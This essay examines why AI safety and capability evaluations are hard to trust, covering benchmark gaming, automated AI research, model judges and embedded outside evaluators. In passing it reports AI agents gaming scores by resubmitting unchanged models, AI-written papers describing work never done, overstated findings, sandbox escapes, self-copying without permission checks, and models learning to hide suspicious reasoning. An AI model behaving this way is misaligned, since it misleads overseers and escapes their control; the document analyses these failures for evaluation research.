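There is no agreed scale for measuring how far AI is from being safe. Yu and colleagues contrast safety scores with temperature readings, which people can compare across thermometers because the scale has fixed physical points, such as the freezing point of water. Only 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed tie their definitions to any established framework, regulation or social standard. Nobody has shown that roughly halving a toxicity score, from 0.48 to 0.23, halves the harm. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models.

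Companies rate risk on verbal scales. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after the hacking incidents. Readers can see that the assessed risk went up, but not by how much, or whether another company means the same by "low".

Even a precise failure rate wouldn't show how close a system is to being safe, because the damage from each failure changes as models improve. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary from April 2026, Mowshowitz repeats Anthropic's point that a model can be the best aligned so far and still have the most dangerous failures, since people give it more important work with less supervision. Suppose an older model fails on one task in 1,000 and each failure costs $100, while a newer one fails on one in 10,000 and each failure costs $10,000. The failure rate is ten times lower, but the expected cost per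 task rises from 10 cents to $1.

Other kinds of engineering have partial scales for safety. Safety Integrity Levels, used for industrial equipment, set target probabilities of dangerous failure. AI developers could do something similar for a known failure in a known setting, such as an agent deleting files it shouldn't. Anthropic's monitoring offers a starting point. It found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls or launched copies of itself without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored uses. Nobody can produce such a rate for a failure that hasn't been imagined yet, or for one that would happen only once.

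### What evaluations still buy

Safety evaluations are still useful. Even a test that detects only 30% of serious flaws usually finds them before the model is released to the public. Finding a flaw is conclusive evidence that the model has one, so a developer can learn a great deal from a test even if passing it would be weak evidence of safety.

One company's disclosure can also prompt another to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the first three break-ins in its records. The fourth was found because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside evaluator.

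Comparisons are also often good enough to act on. A company choosing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 for unsupervised work should clearly prefer Mythos 5.2, because sandbox escapes fell from 39% to 3.1%. That fall doesn't establish how Mythos 5.2 will behave in the company's network, but without published rates the company would have had to rely on the developer's marketing.

Published results also let outsiders hold a developer to its own rules. Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's decision about AI research because Anthropic had stated a threshold and METR had published an estimate close to it. How well this works depends on who controls publication. METR says that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report didn't change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat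 the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

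## AI research aimed at measurable results

AI companies now have AI agents do some of their research. In the simplest setup, an agent improves a model by hill climbing, keeping whatever changes raise a score. Speech researchers worked this way too, but an agent can do it day and night without anyone looking at the results between steps. If the improved model then does the next round of research, any gap between the score and the goal could widen with each generation.

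### Reed's argument

Some forecasters expect that once AI automates AI research, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) will follow quickly, perhaps without leaving the data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees. An isolated system that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its rising scores would not carry over to the world outside. The argument goes roughly like this:

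1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that includes AI.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example won't fix this, because for most tasks the relevant data don't exist at all.
4. Simulation won't fix it either. AI researchers in a data centre can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and much of the data depends on what customers and rivals want, which nobody knows until they act.
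5. The data must therefore come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed gives the card game Dominion as one example. The internet has plenty of advice on how to play it, so a model can learn to write convincing advice without learning to win. Programming is the big exception, because the internet contains code as well as commentary on it.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. Simulated practice can work wherever someone can specify exactly what counts as success, but nobody can do that for running a company or winning an election.

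Reed also considers the reply that AI researchers could invent a much better way of learning, so that a new system would pick up everything else soon after leaving the data centre. Reed answers that researchers couldn't compare ways of learning without a varied set of real problems. But they could measure how fast a system learns games and programming languages it has never seen. Nobody knows whether a system that learns new games quickly would also learn to negotiate quickly, which is a problem for both sides.

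The argument's biggest limit is that it concerns an isolated system, and the leading companies aren't isolated. They sell their models to businesses, and Reed notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. The argument implies that such companies will progress quickly where feedback is plentiful and more slowly elsewhere. It doesn't imply that progress will stop, and Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

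Reed also reads too much into METR's finding that maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Reed takes this to suggest that scores can rise while the share of changes that maintainers would merge does not, but in METR's study that share rose too.

### Agents with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a score to raise for each of ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to two days. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and send the result to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks.

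For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The evaluators combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.2, and a share of zero on any benchmark makes the whole score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by raising just one share. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

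The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, as Reed had feared. This was mostly not a problem when they worked on several, but the tests covered only faults that people already knew how to measure.

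Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The safety researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck. The scoring rule also put single attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero. A fair conclusion is that trying many ideas, with little effort on each, can beat thinking hard about one if there is a decent score to sort them by.

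Automatic monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But the final check for cheating used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the agents didn't recognise as cheating.

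In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%, using only about 2,400 training examples. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that was used to measure the result.

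AI agents can fall short in research even when they have a clear score to aim for. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their findings.

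Fable 5 may be better at research than the 2% suggests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable also did well in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable brought new ideas to the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. The post's scores come from running each solution 200 times, so a lucky run would have little effect on them.

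Contests like this can still overstate an agent's ability. Discussing a similar contest with a small language model, METR warns that the agent's training data may already include the winning ideas, and that the public record contains only the ideas that worked. Results on a small model also may not hold for a large one.

### Research without an automatic score

Much research starts with a question and no agreed way to score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work using the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own inference, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would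 a conference submission.

They rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

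The two agents' judgement was much worse. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for duller ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five hours. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

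Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose. But the reviews weren't borderline, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced many of the same failures.

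Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. By contrast, Inc. Russia reports widespread failures in a test at Carnegie Mellon University, where nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and about 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and its own came out best. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact count is doubtful. Some of the failures are easy to confirm, though, such as figures that contradict the system's own records.

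AI does not seem good enough at telling strong research from weak for people to leave the judging to it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

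Bad judges are especially dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes how automated research could produce a case for the next model's safety that is convincing but contains a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer who wrongly believes that the research has succeeded will go ahead when it could have waited.

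### How far checking explains the results

Agents have done best where a program could check the result, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI's task had a clear score, and the agents still did badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run models for users, although such code is fairly easy to test.

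A score probably helps because it lets an agent try many things and discard the failures. This helps a lot when a series of small changes leads to a good solution, as with Chen's ten faults, but much less when the solution needs an idea that no small change leads to. Successes that can be checked are also easier to notice, so an agent that answers a vague question well may get no credit for it.

People can supply the missing judgement. The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that, for now, pairing researchers with AI is a better way to speed up research than using AI alone. OpenAI's figures fit this view. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

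METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most important evidence on whether such help speeds up AI progress overall. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

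This is hard to reconcile with the idea that automated research will soon stall. But it doesn't refute Reed, because METR measured the speed-up on tasks that are easy to score. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead the index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

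Reed would expect that result, but so would someone who thinks usefulness is rising as fast as the index and has further to go. To tell which is right, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same kind of office work and see whether its results improve as quickly as its benchmark scores.

### Proofs, and what mathematicians want from them

In mathematics, the measure and the goal can be almost the same thing. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however strange the argument looks and whoever or whatever wrote it. Optimisation pressure does very little harm here because a proof found after a million failed attempts is still valid, whereas a lucky score on the hundredth rerun does not mean an agent has learned anything.

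The main remaining problem is that the statement the computer checks may differ from the one people care about. If somebody translates a problem into Lean and accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, an agent can prove anything from them. Experts therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

AI companies have good reason to like this kind of test, and they have had striking successes with it. Rodriguez mentions a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years before AI helped settle it. In September 2026, however, the mathematician Terence Tao published an open letter signed by 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accepted that AI had solved important problems but warned that using open problems as benchmarks was harming mathematics.

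Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article about why AI progress is getting harder to measure, argues that companies announce results on the schedule of a product launch and leave mathematicians to check, organise and explain them. The hurry leaves too little time to search the literature, so a company may present an idea from an obscure paper as new. A proof assistant wouldn't detect this, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not who thought of it first.

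The letter's deeper objection is that if a company solves a hard problem just to show what its model can do, mathematicians may get the answer without the concepts and methods that people develop while working on it. These often turn out to be more useful than the answer and eventually reach textbooks. Tao calls good problems a non-renewable resource, because a field may need years of work before anyone knows which questions are worth asking.

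"Non-renewable" may be too strong. Answers often raise new questions, and people can study a machine's proof or look for a better one. But they get less credit for explaining a result than for being the first to prove it, so many may not bother. How much this matters also depends on the theorem. An engineer who wants proof that a program can't crash may be happy with one that nobody understands.

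STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its submission rules for a similar reason. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission now needs a video in which one of them explains the work. In effect, the committee wants authors to understand their work as well as get a correct result.

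The video is a proxy too. It will catch an author who can't follow the paper at all, but a less honest author could read aloud a clear script written by an AI. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, because the author wouldn't know the questions in advance.

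## Ways to keep a measure informative, and what each costs

Most remedies for a misleading score are themselves proxies, like STOC's video. They can still help a lot, but each fixes only some kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models have seen the questions | Keep questions secret, or write new ones | Outsiders can't check them, and new ones are expensive |
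| The grader marks answers wrongly | Audit the tasks and the grader | Skilled work, repeated for every version |
| Companies publish only their best result | Limit submissions | Good versions may go untested |
| The test leaves out important qualities | Have experts review the work | Slow and hard to repeat |
| Models exploit the test | Read the records of what they did | Far more text than people can read |

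Two other remedies are giving every model equal preparation, which addresses unequal training, and running uplift studies, which address the gap between a score and useful work.

The wrong remedy can make things worse. Keeping questions secret doesn't fix a grader that rejects correct code, and it stops outsiders from finding the fault. Anyone could confirm OpenAI's complaint about the pylint task in SWE-bench because its tests were public. A secret benchmark with the same fault might have misled people for years.

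### Secret questions and limits on submissions

Using a secret test can also expose it. To test a closed model, the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to keep them. Questions written after a model's training ended avoid this problem the first time anyone uses them. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't show that a model is worse. Evaluators can check for a difference in difficulty by running older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

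Secrecy also doesn't stop companies from learning about a test through its scores, as in the earlier example with 500 random answer sheets. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Under the Ladder, most of those random sheets would have revealed almost nothing. However, a team that makes a real but small improvement gets no credit for it.

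Limiting the number of variants also reduces the luck in a published score. In the earlier example, testing three variants instead of 27 would cut the expected excess from 3.6 points to about 1.5. Where feasible, retesting the winner once on fresh questions works better. The company can then try as many variants as it likes, because the second score won't include the luck that helped the winner come first.

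### Adding questions that models fail

A dynamic benchmark grows as models improve. People find cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the benchmark, developers train a new model on the larger set, and the process repeats. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) whether this would keep producing better models.

The analysis makes three generous assumptions: a perfect model exists, people can find the full range of the current model's mistakes, and developers can always build a model that gets at most a share *ε* of the current collection wrong. The first three models then vote on each case. If the starting collection is representative, the vote's error rate is at most a small multiple of *ε*².

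This works because the models share few mistakes. Suppose *ε* is 1%. The first model gets 1% of cases wrong, and those mistakes make up half of the second collection. The second model gets at most 1% of that collection wrong, so it repeats at most 2% of the first model's mistakes. The two models are wrong together on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning limits the third model's overlap with the other two, and adding up the overlaps gives the vote an error rate of at most 0.11%.

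After three rounds, progress can stall. As the collection grows, each old batch of mistakes makes up a smaller share, so a new model can repeat more of those mistakes and still meet the 1% target. The second model could repeat at most 2% of the first model's mistakes, but the tenth could repeat 10% and the hundredth could repeat all of them. Giving the old batches more weight leaves less for the new ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that with any choice of weights, an unlucky sequence of models can keep the vote's error rate above *ε*²/8 forever.

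That is a worst case, so they also ran simulations with small models on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that one model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the vote never reached it. On CIFAR-10, runs stayed about as good or bad as they began, and more rounds didn't improve the bad ones.

A more complicated design runs the three-round process three times, with each run starting from the mistakes left by the previous ones, and then combines the three results. This lowers the error further, to a multiple of *ε*³, but needs nine rounds of data collection. As of 2022, Shirali and colleagues knew of no real study that had used more than 20 rounds.

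Wrong labels are probably a more serious problem in practice. Suppose 2% of the labels are coin flips, and a model gets 1% of the other cases wrong. The model will disagree with half of the coin flips, so about half of its apparent failures will be bad labels. Anyone who collects these failures for a benchmark will collect the bad labels too. OpenAI found something similar in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, where more than half of the tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently were seriously flawed. Anyone who adds questions because models fail them should audit those questions first.

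The theorem is about whether models keep improving, not whether the scores are informative. A dynamic benchmark could stop producing better models and still be good for comparing them. But its scores have no fixed meaning, because the questions change in response to particular models. A model may do badly just because people wrote the questions to defeat a similar one.

### When another model does the marking

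Expert review can cover qualities that automatic tests miss, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. But *EuroExec* (2026), a study of how well models handle European executives' decisions, notes that a second group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding a newer model later means repeating the whole study because the original experts are no longer available.

Model judges are much cheaper and always available, but they make systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its position on the page. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) complains that most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. It proposes using the judge's known error rates instead. In the simplest version of this idea,

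measured pass rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true pass rate, *t* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *f* is the share of bad answers that it passes. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 20%, a measured rate of 76% means a true rate of 80%. But the error rates can change from one model to the next. If a developer has trained a new model to please this judge, *f* might rise to 40%, and the same 76% would then mean a true rate of only 72%.

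People therefore have to keep labelling some answers by hand. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge model is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even the best statistical correction cuts the number of human labels needed by at most half.

For example, the judge might grade yes-or-no questions by answering each one itself and marking the model wrong whenever they disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the model is at least as accurate as the judge, the model is right in at least half of the disagreements, so the judge's "wrong" marks are correct at most half the time.

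Suppose the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time and, in the best case for the judge, are never wrong on the same question. The judge will mark 20% of the answers wrong, and half of those will really be wrong. Without the judge, each human label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the only uncertainty left is which of the answers marked wrong really are wrong, and the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so about 556 labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it. As both become more accurate, the number falls towards 500 but never reaches it. Dorner and his co-authors found even smaller savings in their experiments.

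This calculation assumes that people label a random sample. They could use fewer labels by checking mostly the answers that the judge rejected, but only if the judge rarely passes a wrong answer, and they have to check some of the passed answers to know that. They may also need fewer labels if the judge is clearly better than the tested model. Model judges are therefore least helpful for the newest and strongest models, whose scores people most want to know.

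Removing a judge's known biases is also harder than it looks. Judges often prefer long answers, so one correction is to discount length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps when length is unrelated to quality but hurts when longer answers are better. In one set of summaries, human ratings rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction made it harder to find the best summaries. The correction also hurt slightly on a second dataset, but the reference rankings there came from GPT-4, which may share the bias. Human ratings are therefore needed to tell whether a judge's preference for long answers is a bias.

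### What to report with a score

Better reporting takes the least effort of any remedy. It makes people less likely to draw conclusions the test can't support, but it doesn't improve the test.

An uncertainty interval should match the comparison readers will make. Suppose model A beats model B by 2 points on the same 500 tasks. If A solved 30 tasks that B failed and B solved 20 that A failed, the lead has a margin of error of about 2.8 points and could easily be luck. If A solved 10 tasks that B failed and B solved none that A failed, the margin is about 1.2 points and the lead is probably real. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the two totals. Publishing which tasks each model passed takes almost no extra work and doesn't reveal the questions.

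Error analysis means reading a sample of failures and sorting them by cause. It can show whether a model fails a medical test because it lacks knowledge or puts the answer in the wrong format. The developer should also read a sample of passes, since otherwise lenient graders go unnoticed. A stated claim says what the score is supposed to support, such as "this model can fix small bugs in well-known Python projects". Readers can then check whether the test contains the right tasks to support that claim.

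Benchmark builders can also announce in advance that they will retire a test when the top score comes within the margin of error of the highest score a model could honestly get. SWE-bench Verified had met that condition by February 2026. Setting the rule early matters because a company that is winning or losing on a test has a reason to change its mind about it. Retiring a test interrupts the trends that forecasters use, so builders should run the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

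Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues (2024) put much of this into a checklist in *BetterBench*, with 46 criteria that cover a benchmark from design to retirement. They scored 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. Most didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce, and some of the most widely used had serious problems. They also set up a public website where people could add more assessments. Later guidance, including Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, repeats many of the same points. But Bean's review covered papers only up to 2024, so its poor figures don't show whether the checklist changed how people build benchmarks.

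A developer can satisfy most of a checklist by documenting the data, supplying the code and reporting confidence intervals, even if the test's scores don't predict performance on real work. But without documentation, nobody else can find out whether the test is any good.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester mostly sees how a finished model responds to prompts. If the model behaves well, the tester often can't tell whether training removed a fault or taught the model to hide it. Someone inside the company can look at versions saved during training, the behaviour that training rewarded, and alarms triggered when staff used the model. They can also study unreleased models and ask employees what worries them.

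Outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

In October 2026 Anthropic went much further by giving METR employee-level access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto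 their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Inside access let METR reach a judgement about Anthropic's models that no test of the public ones could have supported. During an 11-week study of the company's research, done under broader redaction rights, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

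The drawback was that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

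OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors" in November. The company says the assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws mainly on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

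| Assessor | First task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
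| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the clearest on publication. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

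This is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

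Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The criticism is fair, but assessors need access as well as independence. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to undermine their developers, and even a fully independent tester could hardly begin to answer that without the training records.

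### New targets, and measures that fail together

Critics often object that every remedy creates another target. Developers can train on questions similar to the secret ones or teach a model to write in the style a judge prefers. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, it may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Even embedded evaluators can come under pressure, because the company chooses them and they may want to be invited back.

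No remedy works forever, but some measures are much harder to do well on without doing the real work. A model can pass weak software tests with a trick, while a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts has to be valid. So before adopting a measure, people should ask how easily someone could raise the score without improving anything else.

They can also set aside one measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. The national test was a good check on the Texas one because no teacher's pay depended on it. An AI company could do the same with a small set of expert reviews that it never uses to train or choose models. The drawback is that those reviews might have helped it build a better model. And if the company responds to a bad result by adjusting the model until the reviews improve, the reviews become a target too.

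Using several measures helps when they have different faults. Suppose *k* measures have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error, relative to that of one measure, is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*

Averaging four measures with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single measure's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four cuts it only to 62.5%, and adding more can't bring it below half, the level two independent measures would reach. A panel of AI judges may be closer to the correlated case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that earlier research found judges from different model families making errors in the same direction, although its own experiments used only one family.

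If evaluators average several measures, a developer can make up for low scores on some by gaming whichever is easiest. Requiring a model to pass every test prevents this, but it also rejects more sound models by chance. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, about 40% of sound models will fail at least one.

Measures fail together when the same cause can distort them all. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can do this to safety tests. A model that remembers the fixes from public projects can also score well on several coding benchmarks built from those projects. Adding another test of the same kind then raises people's confidence without adding much information. For a coding model, maintainers' reviews of its changes to private code would add more than another public benchmark. Training records and monitoring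 of real use are better additions when a model may recognise tests.
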